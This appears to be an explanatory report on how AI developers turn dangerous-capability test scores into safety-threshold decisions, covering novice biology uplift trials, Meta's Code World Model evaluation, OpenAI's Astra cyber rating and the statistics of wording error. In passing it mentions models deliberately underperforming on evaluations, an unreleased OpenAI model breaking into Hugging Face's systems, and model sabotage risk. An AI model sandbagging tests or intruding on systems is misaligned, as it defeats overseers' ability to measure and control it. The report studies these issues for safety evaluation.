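Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models with high benchmark scores give practical help. They ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers chose these models for their results on biology benchmarks and used versions without safety classifiers (filters that block risky exchanges).

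The trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants received training in safety and in using language models, but not in laboratory methods. They had to work out the procedures and choose the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The main outcome was completing three tasks that model making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants had to grow cells, assemble DNA, and produce a virus of a type used in gene therapy.

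| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Access to models didn't significantly increase completion of the core tasks. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but so few people succeeded that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Even if they had doubled the rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect more than half the time.

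The trial did show signs of a smaller benefit. Participants with models grew cells successfully about six days sooner and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also combined results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to models raises the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability of some benefit. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

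The conversation records suggest why models with strong benchmark scores gave so little practical help. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often made mistakes in the exact sequences and materials needed to assemble DNA. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were about as likely to request the right ones. A multiple-choice test would have listed the right material, but a novice in the laboratory had to get it from the model and had little way of checking the answer.

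Some of the necessary skill may also be hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Among people with access to models, those who used them more were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully.

This result is good evidence against treating a high question score as a measure of how much a model would help a novice. It is weaker evidence that the models gave no useful help, because the intervals were wide and there was progress on intermediate steps. The trial included only novices, and a trained biologist might be better at spotting a wrong sequence. All the models dated from mid-2025, so the trial didn't measure how much newer ones would help.

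### A smaller trial of written plans

Reflection AI ran a trial with newer models, but it involved no laboratory work and only 20 people. None had a science background or more than an undergraduate education. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus. An expert scored the plans against 14 requirements and gave extra credit for meeting them in sequence.

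| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| People who scored zero | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Most participants made no progress, even though both models had scored more than twice as high as the human experts on VCT's text questions. This again suggests that novices can't easily turn a model's knowledge into a plan, at least in five hours. The result doesn't show how much the models helped, because no group worked without one.

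One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that score, the group's average would have been about 1. Reflection AI treats the person as an outlier and concludes that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons. The trial is too small to support that conclusion. If one person in ten does far better than the rest, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such people runs from less than 1% to about 45%. For a severe risk, the few who succeed matter more than the median. The score might also reflect that person's own ability rather than the model's help. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

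## How developer safety frameworks use test scores

Reflection AI used test scores and a 20-person trial to reach a conclusion about the risk of releasing its model. A safety framework should set out in advance how a developer reaches such a conclusion, and the developer can use a score in three ways. The score can be an automatic trigger, which determines the decision alone, for example if a developer promises not to release any model that scores above 60% on a named test. It can be an early warning, where a score above a set level leads to further tests and people decide after seeing the results. Or it can be part of an overall judgement, where people weigh the score with other evidence and no particular level has a fixed consequence.

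OpenAI uses scores mainly as an early warning, and Anthropic uses them as part of an overall judgement. In its published decision on a model called Code World Model, Meta compared the model's scores with those of open models that were already available. None of the three companies makes a benchmark score an automatic trigger for its thresholds.

### Thresholds written in words

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) define thresholds by what a model could do or help someone do. Meta's framework does the same, according to *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2026). The table summarizes the main thresholds.

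| Developer | Threshold | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Stand in for the world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
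| Anthropic | Automated research | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or plausibly cause AI progress to double in speed |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out all the engineering for a biological threat without human intervention |
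| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, High | Remove existing limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or carry out novel attacks given only a general goal |
| Meta | Cyber 1 | Break into a well-protected corporate network automatically, from start to finish |
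| Meta | Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them |
| Meta | CB1 | Help spread medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill |
| Meta | CB2 | Help spread high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people |

Some of these definitions contain numbers, but they measure cost or speed. Anthropic counts a cost as competitive if it is within a factor of 5. Its example of doubling the speed of progress is a field that normally advances by a factor of 9 a year, in a combined measure of computing power and efficiency, but makes two years of progress in one, a factor of 81. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a case where a new generation of models takes one fifth as long as it did in 2024. An evaluator would probably need benchmarks to measure the overall pace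 of AI progress, but Anthropic doesn't name any in its threshold.

Another Anthropic threshold, for the risk that a model itself carries out sabotage, depends partly on how people use the model. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model, with the same test scores, could therefore be above the threshold at one company and below it at another.

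The biological thresholds also depend on whether a model gives a novice meaningful help, which question-based tests measure only indirectly. Measuring it directly means comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Hong and colleagues did this in a laboratory, but an eight-week trial is hard to repeat for every release. Developers therefore use faster tests as proxies, and their frameworks differ mainly in what happens after scoring.

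### Scores as an early warning at OpenAI

OpenAI runs a set of automated tests, called scalable evaluations, before it deploys any model that its framework covers. Each has an "indicative threshold", a level of performance that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The process then has three steps:

1. Staff put the results, and anything that affects how to read them, into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders.
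2. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for "deep dives". These include attempts by experts to misuse the model, tests by outside organisations and laboratory studies.
3. The group makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI doesn't give the indicative thresholds in the framework, though they may well be numbers. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the document omits the details of the capability evaluations entirely. Readers therefore can't tell from the framework whether a given percentage on a virology test would trigger a deep dive.

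A score that is too high is more likely to be corrected than one that is too low. A high score leads at least to closer attention, and further tests can correct a false alarm. But if no test reaches its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action, so the evidence that would have shown a score was too low may never be collected.

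OpenAI has some protection against this. The Safety Advisory Group has to consider the quality of the evaluations as well as their results, and it can request a deep dive if it needs more evidence. The tests should approximate everything the expected attacker could get out of the model, so they should use the strongest available settings and the best scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). OpenAI also tests a version of the model that almost never refuses the questions, even if this requires a separate variant. If OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights, elicitation should include further training, since attackers could also train the model further.

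Even then, OpenAI treats each result as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. If it finds that a model is deliberately underperforming on tests, it can either find a way of testing that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's real ability.

Plain answer-string scoring would fall well short of this standard, since it leaves the model no room to reason or use tools.

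OpenAI may change its current thresholds. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after a model called Astra came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* gives the related reason that OpenAI's models are now approaching or crossing thresholds the company first outlined in 2023.

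### Scores as part of a judgement at Anthropic

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The company replaced much of this structure in February 2026.

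The current policy still has thresholds, but Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one. It asks for a strong overall argument that the risk is low. Staff experts assess the evidence and draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and other employees criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the model.

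Without a fixed cut-off score, a small scoring error is unlikely to determine on its own whether a model has crossed a threshold. But people outside the company also can't say in advance which results would show that it had, which makes the company's decision harder to check. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem, writing that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to judge every leading developer's arguments.

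Deciding whether a model has crossed a safety threshold can require a lot of judgement. In early 2026, Anthropic had to determine whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold for automating AI research in the version of its policy then in force. It concluded that the model had not, but Anthropic (2026) admitted in the policy's change log that ruling out the threshold was getting harder and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". So that less would depend on this uncertain finding, it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

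In October 2024, Anthropic also reported in the change log that some of its earlier evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, or sampling several answers and using the best one. Anthropic believed the risk that it had substantially underestimated the models was low, and it began to track such gaps systematically.

Anthropic had a similar problem with safety margins. Its policy at the time called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", but the tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish it. Anthropic said it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques, so it relied on rough predictions and past observations. This is a reason to be wary of any framework that treats a low score as proof that the next, larger model will also be safe.

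### Meta's decision on Code World Model

Code World Model (CWM) is Meta's 32-billion-parameter model for writing and reasoning about code. Before Meta published the weights, its preparedness and security teams tested the model for cyber, chemical and biological risks. They compared it with three open-weight models, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b, to see whether CWM would add to the risk these models already posed.

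Song and colleagues report results from question-based tests and from tasks in which the models could run code. The table gives scores in percent, with the range for the three comparison models in the last column.

| Test | Format | CWM | Other three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Choose one option | 78.1 | 83.2–86.4 |
| WMDP, chemistry | Choose one option | 64.6 | 65.9–76.5 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Choose one option | 63.6 | 61.4–70.5 |
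| Meta BioKnowledge Proxy | Choose one option | 69.5 | 71.1–76.5 |
| Meta BioKnowledge Proxy | Choose all correct options | 28.7 | 35.2–42.2 |
| Meta BioProtocol Proxy | Choose one option | 43.6 | 46.0–51.0 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Choose all correct options | 32.7 | 38.5–47.4 |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | Choose all correct options | 31.2 | 33.2–48.1 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Choose all correct options | 23.8 | 25.7–40.7 |
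| BioLP-Bench | Written answer, graded by a model | 17.7 | 12.5–25.0 |
| Cybench | Hacking challenges, ten attempts | 25.0 | 17.5–27.5 |
| Meta's software exploitation tasks | Hacking challenges, ten attempts | 8.3 | 8.3–16.7 |

All four models also failed to break fully into any of ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a training site for security specialists, but they completed 41% to 54% of the intermediate steps on average.

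Song and colleagues concluded that CWM performs at or below the level of similar open models and is unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risk. This put it within the "moderate" level of Meta's framework, and Meta released it.

The evidence mostly supports the comparison. CWM came last on all eight multiple-choice results for biology and chemistry. Several of the gaps are small relative to the margins of error, which are about ±5 to 8 points on most of these tests, but coming last on all eight is stronger evidence than any single gap.

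The models ranked differently on BioLP-Bench, the only biology test in the table that required written answers. Models had to find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail. CWM, which looked like the weakest of the four on the multiple-choice tests, came second, ahead of Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder. Its 95% confidence interval doesn't overlap with Qwen3-Coder's. The answer format may not be the reason for the different ranking, because BioLP-Bench also covers different material from the other tests.

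The format may also have affected the size of the gaps. On Meta's own test of biological knowledge, CWM was 7 points behind gpt-oss-120b on questions that required choosing one option and 13.5 points behind on questions that required choosing all the correct ones. These were separate sets of questions, so a difference in difficulty could explain some of the change.

### Repairs and prompts in the Code World Model tests

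The models in Meta's tests wrote their replies. To leave enough room for reasoning, the evaluators limited each model to 65,536 tokens, the highest limit that any of the tested models' developers had used. They also used the sampling settings that the developers recommended.

CWM and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes gave their multiple-choice answers in the wrong format. Song and colleagues considered this an artefact of the test, so they had a language model find the final answer in each reply before scoring. They were right to do this, because CWM could otherwise have lost marks on questions it had answered correctly, which would have made release look safer than it was. But where they describe the problem, they don't report how many replies needed repair or how much this changed the scores, and the language model can also make mistakes when it extracts answers.

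The evaluators also compared six system prompts for CWM. A system prompt is a general instruction that comes before the question. This table shows the effect on accuracy, in percent.

| Test | Lowest of six | No system prompt | Highest of six | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 28.8 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 33 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 20.2 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 22 |
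| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 28.9 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 31 |
| ProtocolQA | 48.6 | 53.1 | 53.1 | not in the table |

On the virology and pathogen tests, CWM scored above or below human experts depending on the system prompt. Meta had no cut-off at the expert level, so this didn't affect its decision. Meta used no system prompt for the final text-only tests, which gave CWM its best or joint-best score on three of the four. On the fourth, the pathogen test, an instruction to "take a deep breath" and work step by step produced a higher score. With that prompt, CWM would have scored slightly above Qwen3-Coder's 33.2%, but well within the margin of error.

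Song and colleagues counted a hacking challenge as solved if a model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts, but they scored the biology questions by average accuracy. The difference makes some sense, because a hacker can usually tell which attempt worked, while a novice in a laboratory often can't. The evaluators limited each attempt at the main hacking tasks to 15 minutes because they had seen almost no additional successes after that. The models had only a command line and Python, and the evaluators acknowledge that better tools might have raised the scores.

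A more serious limitation is that the evaluators did no malicious fine-tuning, which is further training to remove a model's reluctance to help or to improve its harmful skills. They assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in developing language models. This assumption is weak for a model with public weights, because an attacker could use a version that someone else had fine-tuned. Skipping this step also falls short of OpenAI's standard, which gives fine-tuning as an example of what to test before releasing weights. Song and colleagues plan to explore malicious fine-tuning for future models. They note that safety training may explain why models sometimes described how to solve a hacking challenge without attempting it.

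### Judging a model by its competitors

Comparing models protects Meta's conclusion from some scoring errors. If a benchmark's wording lowers all four models' scores by the same amount, their order doesn't change, but an error that affects only some of the models can change it. For example, gpt-oss-120b's refusals reached 3% to 4% on Meta's biological knowledge questions, which made CWM look slightly more capable by comparison than it was. That error is on the side of caution, but weak elicitation of CWM alone would understate its capability and therefore its risk.

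The comparison also sets no absolute limit on scores. CWM roughly matched human experts on the three biology tests with an expert baseline, but Meta treated this as acceptable because other open models scored higher. The permitted score therefore rises whenever any developer releases a stronger open model. The best open model scored 40.7% on the text questions of the virology test in Meta's comparison, and 56.4% in Reflection AI's later comparison, which used a slightly different set of text questions.

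The result also depends on which models CWM is compared with. Meta dated its report May 2026, but several references have access dates in September 2025, which suggests that the comparison uses open models from that time. Using older models is more cautious, because newer ones would probably have been harder for CWM to outscore.

Anthropic and OpenAI also allow comparisons with other developers' models, but with more conditions. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to what competitors have already released. If such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also approves the company's outside reviewers, must both approve the Risk Report. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable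 protection. It must first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI made the opposite decision about Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations, which had shown large advances in cybersecurity and in agentic coding, where a model writes and runs software over many steps.

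Being unable to rule the threshold out was enough for OpenAI to restrict its research and training. According to The Free Press Journal, the company paused many research projects that involved Astra or cybersecurity until they could meet a tougher security standard. It also stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Another of OpenAI's unreleased models had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said its stricter measures were partly a response to that breach and also part of a wider tightening of standards as its models become more capable.

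On September 1, after further evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. *Path to Astra* states that the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. The sequence fits the framework's approach of collecting more evidence after a warning, but some precautions also began before the final decision.

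OpenAI gave a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same rating in November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity. OpenAI also said that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

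These results match the wording of the threshold much more closely than any quiz percentage does. They depend little on how a question is phrased, because an exploit either works or doesn't. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes, so part of the claim has support from outside OpenAI. CNA doesn't report how much these findings contributed to the rating.

Cybersecurity is unusually suited to such direct tests because evaluators can let a model attack real software under controlled conditions. They can't ask a model to help someone make a biological weapon and wait to see if it works. Proxy questions, and their problems of wording, format and grading, are therefore likely to remain more important for biological risk.

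### Where likelihood scores enter

None of the developers cites a log-likelihood score as evidence for these decisions. Meta based its conclusion on written replies and completed tasks, even for WMDP, which Li and colleagues designed to be scored by comparing the probabilities of answer letters. For Astra, OpenAI refers to expert assessments and evaluations of agentic skill but doesn't describe its scoring in detail. Anthropic calls its finding on Claude Opus 4.6 partly subjective.

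Likelihood scores for dangerous knowledge appear mainly in research on open-weight models, such as O'Brien and colleagues' work on data filtering and Li and colleagues' work on unlearning. Developers also use likelihoods on harmless benchmarks to track models during training.

Likelihood scores could still influence a release decision indirectly. A developer might adopt a data filter because a likelihood-based test suggested the filter removes hazardous knowledge, then cite the filter as evidence that the model is safe. A score that was too low could also delay fuller tests of a checkpoint, if developers used likelihood scores to decide when those tests were needed. OpenAI's framework provides for evaluating a checkpoint during development if the company expects the model could pose a severe risk before release.

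### What developers promise to disclose

Readers can judge how wording affects a score only if they know how the evaluator produced the score. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations in each area, its reasons for deploying the model, and any other decisive information. It may summarise or redact results for safety or to protect intellectual property.

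Anthropic promises that its Risk Reports will include the evaluations it ran, their results, the other evidence it considered, and its reasoning about each threat. It discloses where it has redacted something and shares the unredacted version with at least 200 employees.

Neither company lists the scoring method among the things it promises to report. A developer could satisfy both lists by naming a benchmark and giving a percentage, without stating whether the model saw the answer options, whether it wrote a reply, or how a grader handled answers in an unexpected form. Any of these choices can change a score by more than 10 points.

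Outside review could fill part of this gap. Anthropic asks its reviewers to judge whether a Risk Report contains enough information to assess the risks, and to publish their findings. It requires a review only when the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one at any time. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a check of whether it has followed its procedures, but that check doesn't cover whether its conclusions were correct.

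GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic keeps its policy separate from such legal requirements and uses other documents to address them where they differ from the policy.

Meta's report on CWM shows that fuller disclosure is practical. Song and colleagues give the sampling settings, token limits, system prompts, number of attempts at each hacking challenge, and refusal rates for 13 tests. They also explain how their confidence intervals combine the uncertainty from having few questions with the variation between a model's replies. An outsider can see from this that a different system prompt would have moved CWM past a competitor on one test. To check the repaired answers, the outsider would also need the original replies, the parser's instructions and the scores before the repair.

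## Whether a wording-sensitive score can decide a threshold

Even when a developer discloses everything about a test, someone has to turn the score into a conclusion about what the model can do. The argument for ruling out a dangerous capability has two premises:

1. The model's score is below the cut-off.
2. The score doesn't understate the capability by more than the safety margin.

If both are true, the capability is below the threshold. The safety margin is the distance between the cut-off and the score at which a model would actually be dangerous. For example, a developer who thinks the danger starts at 70% might set the cut-off at 60%, for a margin of 10 points. Write $s$ for the measured score, $c$ for the cut-off, $T$ for the dangerous score, and $a$ for the score the model would get if the test measured its capability without error. Then:

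$$s < c \quad \text{and} \quad a - s \le T - c \quad \Rightarrow \quad a < T$$

Anyone can check the first premise by counting right answers. The second, where answer wording matters, is much harder to establish. An attacker can use a right answer in any wording, so a model that loses marks because of the benchmark's phrasing is just as useful to them as one that doesn't.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a guide to arguing that a model is too weak to add to cyber risk, asks developers to explain why their evaluation is sufficient evidence that the model can't do the task. *Safety Cases* (2024) says such arguments are conservative only if the developer shows a large margin of safety, because people may find ways to improve a model's capabilities after its release.

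Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's capability because there is no principled way to tell whether an evaluator has drawn out its best performance. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common kind of software bug) in one cybersecurity test. With better scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% in several. A wording error of a few points is tiny by comparison. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which rewording wouldn't correct.

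They are less absolute about misuse, and accept that evaluators could in principle assess this risk if the evaluators were better than attackers at finding dangerous uses of a model. The second premise then only has to hold for what an attacker could get the model to do. That standard is still demanding when the weights are public, because attackers have much the same access as the evaluators.

### Why ruling in fails differently

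To rule a capability in, a developer needs a score at or above the cut-off and a reason to think the score doesn't overstate the capability. According to Barnett and Thiergart, a model that completes a task has conclusively shown that it can do that task. But on a multiple-choice test, the task is choosing an option, and a model can do that without being able to help anyone cause harm.

A model with a high score may have relied on cues in the options, such as the length of the right answer. It may also know the facts without being able to give practical help, as the laboratory trial with novices suggested. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats such tests as stand-ins for abilities that evaluators can't test directly.

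Paraphrasing the wrong options can remove an advantage that a model got from their clumsy phrasing, but the test still measures knowledge of facts, not laboratory skill. Wrongly concluding that a model has a dangerous capability leads to unnecessary safeguards, delay and more testing, while wrongly concluding that it doesn't can make a dangerous model available to the public.

### A model that passes by 0.3 points

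Suppose a test of hazardous knowledge has 300 questions and a cut-off of 60%, with no further safety margin. A model gets 165 right, or 55%. The questions are only a sample of the subject, and the developer wants to know how the model would do on the whole of it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for this situation, assuming that the questions are independent draws from a much larger pool:

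$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{300}} \approx 0.029$$

That is 2.9 percentage points. The developer only needs to guard against the score being too low, so a one-sided 95% limit is enough. It lies 1.645 standard errors above the score:

$$55 + 1.645 \times 2.87 \approx 59.7$$

The limit is below 60%, so the model passes. Paraphrase scoring raised one 3-billion-parameter model's result on ARC-Challenge by 2.7 points. Adding the same amount here would raise the limit to 62.4%, and the developer could no longer rule the capability out.

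This model was already close to the threshold, since it would have failed with 166 right answers even without the correction. Adding the 2.7 points lowers the highest passing result from 165 to 157, so a wording error of this size changes the decision only for models that get between 158 and 165 questions right.

Other assumptions matter just as much for a result this close. Questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage, and a model that fails one is more likely to fail the others. Miller found that allowing for this raised the standard error by about 10% on one reading test and tripled it on another. Even a 10% increase would put the limit here at 60.2%.

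### Why more questions don't remove wording error

The developer could write more questions. This table assumes that the model keeps scoring 55%.

| Questions | Upper limit from sampling error | With 2.7 points added |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 59.7% | 62.4% |
| 1,200 | 57.4% | 60.1% |
| 3,000 | 56.5% | 59.2% |
| 30,000 | 55.5% | 58.2% |

Sampling error shrinks towards zero as questions are added, but the last column cannot fall below 57.7%. About 1,300 questions would be enough for the model to pass with the wording correction. If the wording error were 5 points or more, it could not pass with any number of questions.

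Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, describes the general pattern. His formula has terms for prompts, grading models and settings, but a simplified version for answer wording would be:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{qw}^2}{NV}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions and $V$ is the number of versions of the whole test, each with its own style of wording. The first term is the variation between questions. The middle term covers the effect of a wording style that raises or lowers the score across the whole test, and only adding versions reduces it. The last term covers wording effects that help on one question and hurt on another, which average out as questions are added.

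Ignoring such a term makes the error bars less trustworthy as the data grows. Messing tested this by using language models to grade matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two model replies. Intervals that ignored the choice of grader and prompt should have contained the right value 95% of the time. They did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result of a single setup.

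Likelihood scoring can add to this false precision. Miller recommends using token probabilities where possible because they remove the randomness of sampling a reply, which cuts the variance by two thirds in his example. This is good advice for reducing sampling error, but a narrower interval is also less likely to cover an unmeasured error from wording.

### Where the 2.7 points come from

The 2.7-point shift comes from one of the matched models Janeiro and colleagues trained, a Spanish model whose score rose from 45.1% to 47.8%. Its English counterpart gained 1.4 points. When GPT rather than Claude wrote the paraphrases, the Spanish model gained 4.0 points.

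Large models shifted less on ARC-Challenge in English. The four with 70 to 120 billion parameters gained 0.3 to 0.6 points on ARC-Challenge and 0.8 to 1.4 on MMLU. On HellaSwag, the three that Janeiro and colleagues tested lost about 3 points. So a developer can't assume the correction is always upwards, and adding 2.7 points to a large English model's score may be too cautious.

The figure may also be far too small for a test of hazardous knowledge, and nobody seems to have measured the shift on such a test. It applies only to answer-string scoring, so a developer who scores letters or written replies needs a separate estimate of the error in that format.

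### Rewording the options

The most direct remedy is to write several wordings for every option in the hazardous test and rescore the model. This replaces the 2.7 points taken from elsewhere with a measurement on the hazardous test's own questions. Specialists would need to check the paraphrases, since a small change to a technical term can make a right answer wrong. The evaluator would also have to keep sensitive questions away from outside services.

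Paraphrases of one question are not independent, so six wordings of 300 questions do not amount to 1,800 separate questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. In the worked case, an evaluator who treated every paraphrase as a separate question would get an upper limit of 56.9% instead of 59.7%, and would be much too confident.

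Rewording only the right answer gives a loose upper bound on a model's score. If the model still scores below the cut-off, unfamiliar wording of the right answers probably isn't the reason. But few models would stay below it, because the right answer gets extra chances to score highest. The largest English model that Janeiro and colleagues trained scored 54.4% on ARC-Challenge, close to the invented model here. Rewording every option raised the real model's score to between 56.7% and 58.7%, depending on which model wrote the paraphrases, while rewording only the right answer raised it to between 65% and 70%. With only the right answer reworded, even the smallest model would not have stayed below a 60% cut-off on MMLU.

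When the prompt lists the options, the condition that Wiegreffe and colleagues derived can give a tighter bound by identifying questions on which competition between wordings can't have changed the model's choice. Suppose it holds for 120 of the 135 questions that the invented model got wrong. Competition could then have hidden at most 15 right answers, or 5 points. For instruction-tuned models with two solved examples in the prompt, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that competition could have affected at most 5% of predictions. This guarantee covers only competition, not errors a model makes because it has trouble matching letters to answers.

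### Estimating a margin from the spread

Another approach is to run several versions of the test and base the margin on how much the scores vary. Messing recommends a small pilot study for this. If scores varied with a standard deviation of 2 points between equally good versions, the upper limit in the worked case would rise from 59.7% to 60.8%. Averaging over six versions would lower it to 59.9% if the average stayed at 55%, but wouldn't correct a fault that all six shared.

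It is hard to decide which versions count as equally good. On MMLU, Messing found that accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, which suggests that a small margin is often enough. But he had excluded a fifth prompt that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and as a result the software cut off many of the replies. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

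He was right to exclude it, since versions should differ only in ways that leave the task the same. For the same reason, the spread between scores from letters and scores from answer strings isn't a good basis for a margin, because those formats test partly different skills. O'Brien and colleagues found a 26-point difference between them for Llama on biology questions. A margin that wide would make almost any cut-off useless, and a difference that large is a reason to find out which format is wrong.

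Running several versions also lets a developer choose which score to report. Messing worries about developers who publish the best of many results on a leaderboard. On a dangerous-capability test, developers would be tempted to publish the lowest. If the scores from five versions had a standard deviation of 2 points, picking the lowest would reduce the reported score by about 2.3 points on average, nearly as much as the wording error in the worked case.

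### A written test near the cut-off

A developer could use the likelihood score, which takes less compute, for models far from the cut-off and require written answers from any model close to it. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Flaw or Artifact?*, where they gave seven models the same questions under 12 differently worded prompts. On ARC-Challenge, Google's Gemma 2 9B scored from 25% to 90% under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its choice and another model graded it against the answer key, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

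A score of 25% is no better than guessing, so some of the prompts probably broke the scoring method. Some, for example, changed the option labels from letters to numbers. The steadier average also hides changes in individual answers. In a sample of GPQA Diamond questions, people marked the model's answers the same way under all 12 prompts for only 52% of the questions. But a threshold depends on the average.

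Written answers bring in the grader's errors, and these can be larger than the wording error. Suppose a grader rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 3% of wrong ones, the rates that Feng and colleagues measured for a language model with an answer key. A model that was right 60% of the time would get a reported score of:

$$0.80 \times 60 + 0.03 \times 40 = 49.2$$

The cut-off on reported scores should therefore be about 49%, and a reported 55% would mean the model was actually correct about 68% of the time. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) turns this idea into a formal test. The evaluator estimates the grader's error rates on a calibration set, then adjusts the cut-off for those errors and for the uncertainty in estimating them.

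The choice of grading model seems to matter much less when the grader has an answer key. Hua and colleagues got almost the same ARC-Challenge results from two grading models that both had the right answer. In Messing's study of a safety benchmark, where graders had to judge whether replies were acceptable, differences between three grading models accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall score.

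### Fixing the cut-off to a scoring rule

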